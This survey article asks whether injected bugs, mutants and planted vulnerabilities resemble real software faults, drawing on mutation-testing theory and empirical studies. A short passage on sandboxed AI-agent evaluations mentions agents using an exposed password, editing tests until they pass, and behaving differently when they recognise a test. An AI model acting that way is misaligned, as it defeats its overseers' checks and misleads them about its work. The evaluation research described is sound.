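# Do Injected Bugs and Vulnerabilities Resemble Real Faults?

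## Injected faults, real faults and the ways they can resemble each other

Fault injection is the practice of deliberately putting defects into software. Researchers use it to grade test suites, compare bug-finding tools, train language models to repair code and, more recently, see what AI agents do when they come across a flaw. Each of these uses treats the injected fault as a fair stand-in for a real one, meaning a mistake that a person or an AI system introduced unintentionally while writing code. Whether injected faults resemble real ones is an old question in software engineering, and the answer depends a good deal on what "resemble" means.

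### Why researchers inject faults

Real faults are common in software, but researchers lack ones with a known location, a known cause and an input that triggers them. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues searched the histories of five open-source Java programs and found 1,179 changes that looked like bug fixes. They could get the code to compile in 836 cases, and only 437 came with a test that exposed the fault before the fix and passed after it. After the team separated each fix from unrelated edits in the same change, 357 remained.

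Real bugs are even harder for security researchers to collect. *LAVA*, a 2016 paper by Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues on automatically adding vulnerabilities to C programs, cites an earlier collection of fourteen well-annotated historical bugs that took about six months to build. Public collections also become less useful over time because toolmakers tune their tools to the bugs in them. The LAVA system could add a buffer overflow (an access beyond the end of a block of memory) to a 13,000-line program in about 15 seconds.

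Besides speed, injected faults offer a known answer. Whoever injected the fault knows which line it is on and has the correct version, so they can score a tool as right or wrong. Injection is also very cheap by now. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made about 50,000 faulty versions of 128 Python projects for $1,360 and some 20 hours of one author's time.

The real faults in these comparisons are also selected. According to *Lecture 2*, a set of university course notes on the 2014 study, a fault was included only if someone had reported it, fixed it in a single change and supplied a test that also ran on the old version. Those filters probably favour simple faults. So a finding that injected faults resemble real ones applies to faults that developers found and fixed, which may differ from those still in the code.

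### A small worked example

The same lecture notes use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
min(a, b):
    if a < b: return a
    return b
```

A mutant is a copy of a program with one small, systematic change, and a mutation operator is a rule that produces such copies. The rule "replace one comparison sign with another" can turn `<` into `>` or `<=`. The rule "delete a statement" can remove the `if` line, so the function always returns `b`.

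Now add an invented real fault. Elsewhere in the program, negative numbers stand for missing values. A developer with that in mind changes the condition to `a < b and a >= 0`, and breaks the function for anyone who passes an ordinary negative number. Here is what each version returns:

| Version | min(1, 2) | min(2, 1) | min(5, 5) | min(-3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 5 | -3 |
| Mutant: `<` becomes `>` | 2 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) | 5 | 4 (wrong) |
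| Mutant: `if` line deleted | 2 (wrong) | 1 | 5 | 4 (wrong) |
| Mutant: `<` becomes `<=` | 1 | 1 | 5 | -3 |
| Real fault: extra check on `a` | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 (wrong) |

The test min(2, 1) catches the `>` mutant but misses the deletion, because `b` is the smaller number. No test can catch the `<=` mutant. It takes a different branch from the original only when `a` equals `b`, and then both versions return the same number, so testers call it an equivalent mutant.

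The mutation score is the share of mutants that a test suite detects. A suite containing only min(2, 1) detects one of three mutants (33%), or one of two (50%) if the equivalent mutant is excluded. Just and colleagues define the score as a percentage of mutants, while Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, divide by only the non-equivalent ones. The second definition is cleaner but harder to apply because, as the textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) explains, no general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant.

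A triggering test fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. Of the four tests, only min(-3, 4) is a triggering test for the developer's mistake. It also catches both detectable mutants. Researchers call this kind of link coupling, meaning that tests that expose the mutant tend to expose the real fault, or the other way round.

Every test that exposes the developer's mistake also catches the two mutants, but the reverse does not hold. A suite made of the first three tests catches both mutants, and so gets a perfect score on the non-equivalent ones, but misses the real fault. The formal definition of coupling that Just and colleagues cite requires tests that detect the simple faults to also detect the complex one, and this case fails that requirement. Later studies measure coupling in several different ways. Mutation testing rests on the assumption that cases like this are uncommon,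 and on the hypotheses that programmers write nearly correct code and that tests good enough for small faults also catch large ones.

### Five ways to make a fault

Making faults by rule is the oldest automated method. Yang and colleagues' version parses each function and randomly removes a loop, changes an operator or applies one of a dozen other transformations. About 40% of the results broke at least one existing test, and producing them cost almost nothing. LAVA uses far more elaborate rules. It traces a program as it runs, finds input bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, and changes the program so that a later memory access depends on those bytes.

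People can also write faults by hand. Hutchins, Foster and colleagues did this in 1994 for *Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria* because they had little information about faults in production software. Ten people, mostly working without knowledge of each other's choices, drew on their experience to write faults that were as realistic as possible. The team then discarded more than 55 that almost no test detected and more than 113 that too many tests detected, and kept 130. The final set was therefore shaped as much by the needs of the experiment as by judgments of realism, and Hutchins and colleagues warn that their faults do not necessarily represent those found in practice.

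Fix reversal means undoing a past repair. Just and colleagues recreated each of their 357 faults by applying the developer's fix in reverse to the repaired program, which is about as close to a real fault as a deliberate edit can get. Yang and colleagues use a looser version, asking a language model to undo an old change in the current code, where the surrounding lines may have changed since. Other datasets reverse commits chosen partly by the size of the edit, but undoing a commit that added a feature does not bring back a fault.

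The quickest way to get a plausible-looking bug is to ask a model to write one. Yang and colleagues gave the model a working function and asked it to introduce an error; 56% of the attempts broke a test, at 0.38 cents each. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of instruction to an agent that could explore a whole project and run its tests.

Finally, a model can introduce faults by mistake while doing other work. Sonwane and colleagues ask the agent to add a new feature, and keep the result as a fault if an existing test breaks. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a related method, in which a model's failed repairs become the next round of faults. By the definition above, these are real faults written by an AI, although the researchers set up the tasks and looked for failures. Sonwane and colleagues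 note that their method loses its value once the model can add features without breaking things.

Some methods don't fit neatly into one category. Yang and colleagues also have a model rewrite a function from its header and description alone, without asking for a bug, and 35% of those rewrites broke a test. Some will be genuine mistakes, but others may have failed only because the description left out something the test checks. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a method that combines fix reversal and instruction, in which a model learns from real fixes how to introduce similar faults into other code.

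### Four kinds of resemblance

An injected fault resembles a real one in form when the edits are similar in size, wording and the number of files they touch. Sonwane and colleagues compared their feature-addition faults with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real GitHub issues. The feature-addition faults changed 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the real tasks, and about eleven times as much text. Most of that text is presumably the new feature rather than the mistake inside it, but anyone looking at the edit sees both.

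Two faults resemble each other in behaviour when they cause the same failures as the program runs. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) discusses a real fault in which a developer left out a check for an empty value. A standard mutation operator leaves the check in the code but replaces its condition with "true". The two faulty versions behave identically, yet score only 0.48 on a measure of textual similarity where 1 is a perfect match.

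Distribution describes which kinds of fault occur across a whole collection, where, and how often. Sonwane and colleagues had a language model sort several collections by type. The SWE-smith faults leaned heavily towards errors in logic and conditions, while the feature-addition faults had a spread closer to that of human-written changes. Faults from the agent told to write bugs clustered around corrupted internal state and data that two parts of a program wrongly share. The prompt had asked that agent to focus on shared state and side effects, so the clustering may reflect the prompt more than how models write bugs when left to choose. Sonwane and colleagues instead read it as a weakness of deliberate bug-writing.

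Response is how well a tool, a person or a model handles the fault. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models each reviewed the same 42 hardware designs twice, once with errors that a language model had made while writing the design and once with mutants. They missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 mutants.

An injected fault can resemble a real one in some of these ways but not others. In the min example, changing `<` to `>` and changing `<` to `<=` are nearly the same edit, but the first makes the function return the larger number and the second leaves its result unchanged. In a large study, Ojdanic and colleagues found that most of the mutants closest in text to a real fault behaved very differently from it.

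Two bugs that crash a program on exactly the same inputs can still differ in how easily a testing tool finds them. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues point out that a program can check a secret four-byte trigger all at once or one byte at a time. The same inputs cause the crash either way. But a fuzzer, which searches for crashes by running software on very many generated inputs, may be able to guess the bytes one by one if the program checks them separately, whereas it has to guess all four together if the program checks them at once.

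A whole collection of injected faults can also resemble real faults in one respect but not another. Using the same agent software, Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 66.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, 65.9% of the SWE-smith faults and 41.4% of the feature-addition faults. The SWE-smith faults therefore look more realistic in difficulty, but the feature-addition faults look more realistic in distribution, so calling either collection "realistic" doesn't tell a reader much without saying in which respect. The comparison of repair rates is loose, because the collections cover different projects and human engineers had screened SWE-bench Verified for tasks that are possible to solve.

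### Which resemblance matters

Only a mutant's behaviour matters for grading a test suite, because tests run the program and check its output, not its source code. A mutant that no developer would write can still be useful if it fails where a real fault would. *Fault-Based Testing* adds that a useful mutant should differ from the original on only a small part of the tests, since one that fails everywhere can't distinguish a good suite from a bad one.

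Other uses of injected faults require a closer resemblance to real ones. The same chapter describes using injected faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a team injects 100 faults, and its tests find 80 of them along with 40 real ones. If the tests find real faults at the same rate, the program had about 50, and about 10 remain. Assuming equal rates requires the injected faults to match the real ones in kind and in difficulty, and the chapter calls the necessary assumptions "troubling".

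Injected faults have to meet a still higher standard in tests of AI agents, which usually run in a sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes sandboxes as isolated environments for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. The agent's shell commands and code run inside the sandbox, which limits its access to outside systems so that harmful actions do no damage there. Test builders plant flaws to see how the agent chooses to respond. An agent that finds an exposed password might report it, ignore it or use it. An agent with a failing test might repair the code or take a shortcut, which means getting credit for the task without doing what was asked, such as by editing the test until it passes. Builders can't rely on a real flaw turning up at the right moment, and they know where a planted one is, so they can check the agent's actions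 against it.

An agent, unlike a test suite, reads the code. In an example from Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, the injected line corrupts memory only when four bytes of input equal the constant `0x6c617661`, which spells "lava" in ASCII. A fuzzer that only runs the program never encounters the spelling, but a language model reading the source may well recognise it and may then behave differently than it would at work. Researchers call such recognition evaluation awareness. The distribution of flaws can also reveal a test, since a dozen security holes in one small, tidy project look odd even if each would pass on its own. If planted flaws are easier to notice than real ones, as the mutants were for the hardware reviewers, a test will overstate how often an agent would spot real flaws.

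## The theory of small mistakes and the record of real fixes

Mutation testing grew out of two assumptions about programmers' mistakes. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) reported that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, which they called the coupling effect. They also assumed that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct", an idea researchers now call the competent programmer hypothesis. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) points out that the 1978 paper gave no proof of this second assumption.

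### The two hypotheses, stated exactly

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, turned both ideas into claims that someone could prove or refute. If a program P is meant to compute a function f, the competent programmer hypothesis is that either P or some program close to it does. A tester chooses a set of neighbouring programs and looks for a set of test inputs that meets two conditions. P must give the right answer on every input, and each neighbour that behaves differently from P must give a different answer from P on at least one.

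If the tester finds such inputs and the hypothesis holds, P is correct. If P were wrong, one of the neighbours would compute f, and that neighbour's output would differ from P's on at least one test. But P gave the right answer on every test, and so would the neighbour, so their outputs can't differ.

But the neighbourhood is usually far too large to check, so testers check a much smaller set, the mutants. For the rest, they rely on the coupling effect, the idea that inputs that distinguish P from its mutants should also distinguish it from its other neighbours. Budd and colleagues proved this for decision tables, which are grids listing conditions and the actions to take when they hold. Their proof requires several assumptions, the most restrictive being that no two rules lead to the same set of actions.

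They also showed that the coupling effect can fail without that assumption, using two decision tables with four yes-or-no conditions. Table A acts when conditions 1 and 3 have the same answer, and Table B acts when conditions 2 and 4 do. Eight of the sixteen possible inputs are enough to catch every mutant of Table A, yet the two tables agree on all eight. When the answers are no, no, yes, no, only Table B acts. Few people would call Table B a near miss for Table A, though. Budd and colleagues had counted every table with the same conditions and actions as a neighbour, which made the coupling effect harder to satisfy than a realistic idea of closeness would.

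For ordinary programming languages, most of the support comes from experiments. According to a reader's notes on *Hints on Test Data Selection*, the 1978 team selected more than 22,000 higher-order mutants (programs with several mutations at once), and the team's tests caught all of them. Jeff Offutt later ran larger experiments of this kind. In his experiments, tests that caught the single mutants also caught up to 99% of the double mutants and 99% of a sample of triple mutants, according to *The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2017).

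Offutt distinguished the mutation coupling effect, which links simple mutants to complex mutants, from the general coupling effect, which links simple faults to complex faults of any kind. His experiments support the mutation version, in which every complex mutant is a combination of simple ones. A complex real fault may not be built that way.

### When two errors cancel out

Two errors can hide each other. Imagine a car park where the first hour is free and each later hour costs $2:

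```
charge(hours):
    billable = hours - 1
    return billable * 2
```

One standard mutant changes the minus sign to a plus. Another changes the multiplication to an addition. Here is what each version charges for five hours and for two:

| Version | charge(5) | charge(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 2 |
| Minus becomes plus | 12 (wrong) | 6 (wrong) |
| Times becomes plus | 6 (wrong) | 3 (wrong) |
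| Both changes together | 8 | 5 (wrong) |

A suite containing only charge(5) catches each mutant separately but misses the program that has both. In that program, the billable time is too high and the missing multiplication makes the price too low, so the two errors cancel out at exactly five hours. The coupling effect fails for this suite but holds once charge(2) is added. Examples like this are easy to construct, so the coupling effect is "probabilistic rather than absolute", in the words of Liu's notes on Offutt's *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect*.

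To estimate how often errors should cancel each other out, Gopinath and colleagues model a program as two steps with one error in each. The first step passes a wrong value to the second. A test misses the combination only if the faulty second step turns that wrong value into the right final answer.

If the second step accepts m possible inputs and can return n possible outputs, it could be any of n^m functions. Cancellation requires the wrong input to produce the right answer, which fixes one output and leaves n^(m−1) functions. The chance of cancellation is therefore n^(m−1)/n^m, or 1/n, so a test that catches the first error alone still catches it in the pair with probability 1 − 1/n.

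The formula puts the chance of cancellation at about one in four billion for a step that returns a 32-bit integer, but at one in two for a step that returns only yes or no, such as a permission check. The theory therefore gives the least assurance about some of the code where a missed fault would matter most.

The calculation also treats every possible faulty function as equally likely, but real mistakes tend to be close to the correct code. In the car park example, both errors leave the charge within a few dollars of the correct one, so they could cancel without much luck. Gopinath and colleagues argue case by case that closeness shouldn't make cancellation common, but they concede that they can't assign probabilities to the cases.

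They checked the prediction on 25 Apache Commons libraries, a family of open-source Java projects. They undid old commits one at a time in the latest version of each library, kept the reversals that made a test fail, and combined these in random pairs. Across 1,126 pairs, more than 99% of the tests that had caught the separate changes also caught the combination.

That is strong evidence that unrelated faults rarely hide each other. But two random edits in a library of 20,000 lines will often be in different parts of the code and never interact. The team also made edits that didn't undo bug fixes. Hiding may be more common when errors occur along the same path. Gopinath and colleagues cite work by Androutsopoulos and colleagues in which one test in ten triggered an error that never reached the output.

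The theory doesn't cover some pairs of edits. A function that swaps two values might contain the line `x, y = y, x`. Changing both names on the right turns it into `x, y = x, y`, which does nothing. This takes two edits to the text, but the result can't be split into two steps with one error each. Gopinath and colleagues treat it as a new fault in its own right, and the 1 − 1/n result doesn't apply to it.

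### What the hypotheses leave open

Even if both hypotheses are true, a mutant would not necessarily look like a real mistake. Under the competent programmer hypothesis, a faulty program is close to the correct one, but a single line of code has many close variants and a mutation tool tries only a few. The coupling effect concerns only which tests fail.

In *Mutations*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) doubted that anyone had shown that tests which catch one-token mutants also catch real faults. (A token is the smallest unit of code, such as a name, a number or an operator.) Coupling experiments draw their complex faults from all combinations of simple ones, whereas developers' faults come from a smaller set that is close to correct code. A test suite might catch 90% of the combinations and still miss most real faults because they fall in the other 10%.

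Many researchers who build fault-injection tools try to make their faults look like real ones. Ojdanic and colleagues found that such projects usually define realism by textual measures, such as the number of tokens changed, and the team questions whether faults chosen that way are suitable for grading tests. For code that a person or a language model will read, the bugs that developers have fixed show what a realistic fault looks like.

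### How large real fixes are

In an early study of a single program, DeMillo and Mathur examined 296 errors in the typesetting system TeX and found that 21% were simple, meaning that they involved one token. Gopinath and colleagues set out to do the same for more than 5,000 GitHub projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell.

The researchers had too many changes to label by hand, so they labelled 4,800, trained a classifier on 4,000 of them and used it to pick out the bug fixes among the unlabelled changes. It correctly classified 79% of the 800 they had held back. They then drew random samples of changes and, for each separate edit, averaged the number of tokens added and the number removed.

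In bug fixes, the average edit involved 4.2 tokens in C and Java, 4.4 in Python and 4.5 in Haskell, whereas a typical mutation operator changes one. Depending on the language, between 19% and 35% of the edits involved only one token, and 80% involved about five or fewer. Fixes confined to a single spot, which should most resemble mutants, still averaged 3.1 to 3.9 tokens.

Real fixes differed from mutants even more in the kind of edit than in its size. In single-spot fixes, about two-thirds of edits in C, Java and Python and 80% in Haskell matched no standard mutation operator. Replacing one binary operator with another, the textbook mutation used in the `min` example (`<` to `>`), accounted for 0.65% of edits in C and less in the other languages.

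Gopinath and colleagues conclude that a real fault is "seldom equivalent" to a traditional mutant, but their tables suggest a slightly milder conclusion. Roughly a third of single-spot edits outside Haskell fell into a standard mutation class, mostly one variable swapped for another or a changed constant. However, popular mutation tools often leave out variable swaps because almost any name in a program could replace almost any other.

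Misclassified changes are another reason to treat the token counts with caution. In C, bug fixes and other changes were almost exactly the same size, at 4.19 and 4.17 tokens. Fixing a bug may be like any other editing, but the classifier is wrong one time in five, which would blur a real difference between the two groups. In the hand-labelled changes, bug fixes averaged 6.5 to 10.7 tokens. Better labels would probably show a larger difference between real faults and mutants.

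### Rebuilding real bugs out of mutations

Counting tokens may exaggerate the difference between mutations and real bugs, since one mutation can change several tokens and developers often include unrelated edits in a fix. For a more direct test, Stein and colleagues took 397 bugs from five Java projects in Defects4J and asked whether any chain of mutations could turn the fixed code back into the buggy code. Defects4J is a public collection of real bugs whose fixes have been checked and separated from other edits.

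The researchers converted each file into a tree of its code structure, so that differences in spacing and comments wouldn't count. A search program then applied mutations to the fixed tree one after another, always prioritizing the path that seemed to bring it closest to the buggy one. The 397 bugs involved 471 changed files, each counted separately.

With the eleven default operators of Pitest, a widely used Java mutation tool, the search rebuilt 14 of the 471 files (3%) exactly, each with a single mutation. Stein and colleagues added five more flexible operators, including one that swaps any valid name for another and one that deletes any method call. That raised the total to 27 files, some of which needed as many as four mutations.

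The bugs weren't especially complicated, but the operators failed to recreate them for a common reason. Many buggy versions contained a method call that the fixed version lacked. To recreate one, an operator would have to choose the right method from everything available and put the call in the right place. Whole conditional blocks, such as a check for an empty value, raised the same problem.

Stein and colleagues therefore believe that the competent programmer hypothesis still holds, even though the mutants don't look like the bugs. Many of the incomplete chains had covered about half of the required changes. By doubling the length of those chains, they estimate that four or fewer mutations would recreate 40% of the bugs and twenty or fewer would recreate 80%, if suitable operators existed.

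Twenty mutations is a lot for a program that is supposed to be nearly right, and that estimate is low. It leaves out the files where the search made no progress, roughly a fifth of the total, and assumes that the half of a bug the search missed is as easy to reach as the half it found. The study also excluded some changes that were too large for the software to compare.

Stein and colleagues disagree with Gopinath and colleagues in large part over what "small" means. Gopinath and colleagues expect a nearly correct program to be about one standard mutation away from a correct one. Stein and colleagues allow several mutations, and they admit that their own results would count strongly against the hypothesis under the stricter definition. The two teams agree that ordinary mutants do not closely match the form of the bugs that developers fix.

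### Injecting faults in the proportions found in the field

If standard operators produce the wrong mix of faults, one remedy is to count real faults first and base the injection rules on them. Engineers who study how systems cope with failure did this well before the large GitHub studies. Christmansson and colleagues sorted field defects by meaning, such as errors in an algorithm or in the order of operations, and injected errors to match. This sorting requires a person who understands the program, so the method is hard to turn into a simple rule for editing text.

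According to Gopinath and colleagues' summary, Duraes and Madeira collected several hundred faults from nine open-source C projects and classified each as missing, wrong or extra code. Missing code accounted for 64% of the faults, wrong code for 33% and extra code for only 2.7%. The invented fault in the `min` example, where a developer added an unnecessary check, belongs to the extra-code group.

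These figures suggest that deleting code is a more realistic way to inject a fault than changing an operator. A developer who forgets to handle an empty list leaves the same gap as a mutation tool that removes the handling code. The main difference is that a careless deletion can leave behind a helper function or comment that a developer who never thought of the case wouldn't have written.

Gopinath and colleagues report that their data conflict with these proportions, because edits that added code were about as common as edits that removed it. That is true across all bug fixes, but in single-spot fixes, additions outnumbered removals by about two and a half to one in C, Java and Python, which is considerably closer to the older result. Also, Duraes and Madeira classified whole faults, while Gopinath and colleagues counted separate stretches of changed text, so a fix that extends a condition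 can appear in their counts as a replacement.

Proportions from nine C projects may not suit a Python web service. Gopinath and colleagues found that the common kinds of edit differed clearly between languages. Injected faults can also match the overall mix and still be in places where a developer would not have made them.

### Google's high-priority bugs

These records don't show whether odd-looking mutants fail the same tests as real bugs. Just and colleagues tested this directly in experiments with test suites and found that 73% of real faults were coupled to mutants. The largest industrial evidence comes from Google, where a system described in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) had produced 14.7 million mutants over six years. When a developer submits a change for review, the system mutates the changed lines and displays a few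 of the mutants that the existing tests fail to catch, as a hint that another test is needed.

Most of the 14.7 million mutants have no known connection to a bug. Petrović and colleagues used them to study how developers behaved. The more often mutants had appeared on a file, the more test code developers wrote for it and the fewer later mutants went undetected. To study the link to real faults, the researchers separately analyzed 1,502 recent high-priority bugs with almost 400,000 mutants.

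They took the code before and after each fix and generated every mutant their system allowed on the lines the fix changed. A mutant counted as coupled to the bug if the tests missed it in the buggy version and the test that came with the fix caught it in the repaired version. A warning about such a mutant would have revealed a gap in the tests for those lines before the bug did any damage. By this measure, 1,043 of the bugs, or about 70%, had at least one coupled mutant.

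With the first three tests already in place, the `min` fault would have been among the other 30%, because no mutant would have survived for the new negative-number test to catch.

The criterion for coupling is fairly easy to meet. The median fix touched 46.5 lines, and there were more than 250 mutants for every bug, any one of which was enough to count the bug as coupled. Petrović and colleagues also don't compare the bug fixes with ordinary changes that added tests. Those tests would presumably catch some previously missed mutants too, so it is hard to know how much of the 70% is specific to bugs.

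The bigger limitation is that the study is retrospective, so the test that caught the mutant came from someone who already knew about the bug. A developer who saw only the mutant might have ignored it, or written a different test that caught the mutant and missed the bug. Worse, a developer who believed the buggy code was right could have written its wrong answer into the test as the expected one. The evidence supports only what Petrović and colleagues claim, that the mutants could have prevented the bugs. To find out how many they would have prevented, Google would need to show mutants on some randomly chosen changes, withhold them on others and count the bugs that followed.

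Bugs without a coupled mutant are especially interesting for anyone who wants to plant believable flaws. Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of them:

| Reason no mutant was coupled to the bug | Bugs |
|---|---|
| An operator in use was too weak, for example because it never deleted `return` or `break` | 14 |
| A known type of operator would have worked, but Google's system left it out | 13 |
| No obvious operator exists | 23 |

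Many of the 13 involved a wrong name. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2016), in *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better*, had already built operators for such mistakes. Their tool replaces a variable or function with another of the right type from the same part of the program, or a constant with one that appears elsewhere in the project. Together, the new and traditional operators produced mutants coupled to 80% of 253 real faults. But the new operators produced about four times as many mutants as the traditional set, more than a reviewer at Google could be expected to examine.

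The 23 bugs with no obvious mutation operator included subtle configuration changes, where the old setting had been valid, and mistakes in a specification or protocol. Mutating code can reveal a badly implemented algorithm, but it helps little when the code correctly implements the wrong one. A misconfigured sandbox is closer to these cases than to the 70%, so the Google result is no evidence that a mutation tool would produce realistic misconfigurations.

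### Bugs in code written by AI

People wrote most of the code behind these records, but AI models are writing a growing share of new code. In a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 84% of developers said they used AI tools or planned to. If models make different mistakes from people, the mix of faults in these records is becoming outdated.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews 126 studies in an edition that now runs to June 2026. The studies most often report functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. Gao and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the bugs to hallucination, in which a model refers to something that doesn't exist, such as an object. Ordinary mutation tools don't produce such bugs because they rearrange existing code.

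These counts are weak evidence of the new mix of real faults, because they reflect what researchers chose to look for and some of the studies examined models that are now years old. Different models also tend to produce different patterns of bugs, so a collection of one model's bugs may poorly represent those of its successor.

Many of the stranger bugs probably never reach a finished project either. In one survey that Gao and colleagues describe, 34 practitioners and researchers said that syntax errors and other low-level mistakes in AI-written code were the easiest to fix, and that editors with live checking helped them spot most problems. The bugs they found hard to diagnose came from misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, which are more like developers' own mistakes. If the obvious errors are removed before anyone saves the code, the remaining bugs may look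 more human than those in a model's raw output. Bugs that an agent introduces while adding a feature are a partial exception, because the surrounding edit can span several files.

Misunderstandings of the prompt fit the theory poorly. Respondents found them harder to fix than other bugs because the code was so far from what the prompt specified that they had to prompt again or rewrite much of it by hand. Budd and colleagues' competent programmer hypothesis assumed a programmer who understood the task well. When a model produces tidy, working code for a different task, there may be no correct program within a few small edits, so a one-token mutant is a poor imitation of this kind of mistake.

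## Test-suite experiments comparing mutants with real faults

Mutants rarely look like developers' mistakes, but they may still fail the same tests. Since the 1990s, researchers have been checking whether they do by running test suites on both mutants and real faults.

### Real faults from a single program

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants, hand-written faults and real faults in eight C programs. All 38 real faults came from Space, a 5,905-line program from the European Space Agency. The other seven programs had at most 513 lines each and contained the faults hand-written by Hutchins and colleagues.

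For each program, the team drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests from a large pool and measured the share of mutants and the share of faults that each suite caught. In Space, the median suite caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults. In the other programs, suites caught a larger share of the mutants than of the hand-written faults, with average gaps of 6 to 34 percentage points.

Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants are about as hard to detect as real faults and that hand-written faults are harder to detect. But Hutchins and colleagues, who produced the hand-written faults, had discarded more than 113 candidates because too many tests caught them. The remaining faults may be harder to detect more because of this filtering than because people can't write realistic bugs. Andrews and colleagues also noticed the filtering, and suggested that researchers who want difficult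 mutants could select them the same way.

No program had both real and hand-written faults, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the kind of fault from the effect of the program. Space is more than ten times as long as any of the other programs, and its mutants were harder to catch than most of theirs. The close match between 75% and 76% might not recur in a program of a different size.

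Equal averages also don't show that the suites that catch more mutants catch more real faults. If half the suites caught 65% of the mutants and 85% of the real faults, and the other half did the reverse, both averages would be 75%, but the suites with higher mutation scores would catch fewer real faults.

Namin and Kakarla studied this relationship in 2011, again using Space but with a different mutation tool. According to the summary by Just and colleagues, the correlation between a suite's mutation score and its ability to catch the real faults was weak. It was considerably stronger in five small Java classes, but graduate students had written the faults in those classes by hand.

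### Adding one test at a time

Settling the matter required far more real faults, so Just and colleagues isolated 357, which became the Defects4J collection. Their main experiment used pairs of test suites. In each pair, the first suite passed on the faulty program, and the second differed only by one new or strengthened test that exposed the fault. They generated about 230,000 mutants from the classes that the fixes had changed and checked whether the second suite caught any mutant that the first had missed.

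It did for 262 of the 357 faults (73%), and Just and colleagues counted those faults as coupled to mutants. Some faults had several triggering tests, so there were 480 pairs of suites in all. The results depended heavily on whether the extra test ran any code that the other tests had never run:

| Effect of the extra test on coverage | Pairs of suites | Pairs in which the mutation score rose | Average number of extra mutants caught |
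|---|---|---|---|
| It ran new code | 222 | 209 (94%) | 28 |
| It ran no new code | 258 | 153 (59%) | 2 |

A test that runs a piece of code for the first time will usually catch some mutants there, even if those mutants are unrelated to the fault. The 59% is therefore better evidence of a link between mutants and real faults, because in those pairs other tests already ran the same code and the extra test could only check it more carefully.

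The mutation score can also rise very little when a suite gains a test that catches a real fault. When the extra test ran no new code, it caught no additional mutants in 40% of cases and only one to three in another 45%. With roughly 640 mutants per fault, catching two more would raise the score by about 0.3 percentage points, which a developer would hardly notice.

The mutants most often involved came from replacing a comparison, replacing a logical operator such as "and", or deleting a statement. Just and colleagues suggest that a test can easily run such code without detecting the change. For example, a test may execute a line that saves a record but never check that the record exists.

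Like the Google study, this one has no comparison with tests that developers added for other reasons, so it isn't clear how much of the 73% is specific to real faults.

In a second experiment, Just and colleagues used three tools to generate 35,141 test suites automatically. For 194 of the faults, they could compare suites that caught the fault with suites that missed it. For 182 of those faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites ran. In four of the five programs, mutation score correlated more strongly with fault detection than coverage did.

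### Faults that no mutant matched

The team inspected the 95 uncoupled faults by hand. Better mutation operators might have helped with 32 of them. In one, a developer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last:

```
faulty:  name.indexOf('.')
fixed:   name.lastIndexOf('.')
```

For the name `a.b.c`, the faulty version returns position 1 and the fixed version returns position 3. The two versions agree on any name with a single dot, so a test must use a name with more than one dot to expose the mistake. A mutation tool could swap such pairs of library methods, but the usual operators don't.

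In another case, a developer inserted text into a web page without first escaping its special characters:

```
faulty:  toolTipText
fixed:   htmlEscape(toolTipText)
```

A simple rule that replaces a call with its own argument would recreate this documented developer mistake, but standard mutation tools leave the rule out. The example is useful to anyone who plants security flaws, because missing escapes can let an attacker insert code into a page.

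For the other 63 faults, Just and colleagues could find no suitable operator:

| Type of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or oversimplified algorithm | 37 | The fix modifies or rewrites the algorithm |
| Extra code | 7 | A special case returns too early, and the fix deletes it |
| Wrong but related method | 5 | `getPct(v)` where the program needed the cumulative version, `getCumPct(v)` |
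| Mistake that depends on context | 4 | One line reads a value directly instead of calling the method that first checks whether it is empty |
| Numerical error | 4 | `u * v == 0` as a check for whether either number is zero |
| Broken assumption about a library | 3 | A lookup table uses keys that Java can't reliably compare |
| One specific wrong value | 3 | A table gives the web code for Ê as the code for Ë |

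The check in the numerical example can wrongly report that one of the numbers was zero because computer integers have a limited range. In Java, 65,536 times 65,536 is too large for a standard 32-bit integer, so the program keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the result, which are all zeros. The check looks harmless because, in ordinary arithmetic, a product is zero only when one of its factors is.

The fixed version checks `u` and `v` separately. A mutation tool can easily alter that line, for instance by changing "equals" to "does not equal", but such a mutant fails on ordinary numbers, so ordinary tests already catch it. The real fault fails only on certain very large numbers. The test that exposes it therefore catches no new mutants, although the line has many.

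The context-dependent faults are hard to imitate because a mutation can affect more of the program than the original mistake did. In one program, a method called `getCategoryCount` checks for missing data, but one line elsewhere bypassed that check. Mutating the check inside the method breaks it for every caller and makes many tests fail, whereas the developer's mistake broke only one caller. Mutation tools cannot reproduce faults involving extra code because the tools start from the fixed program, where that code no longer exists.

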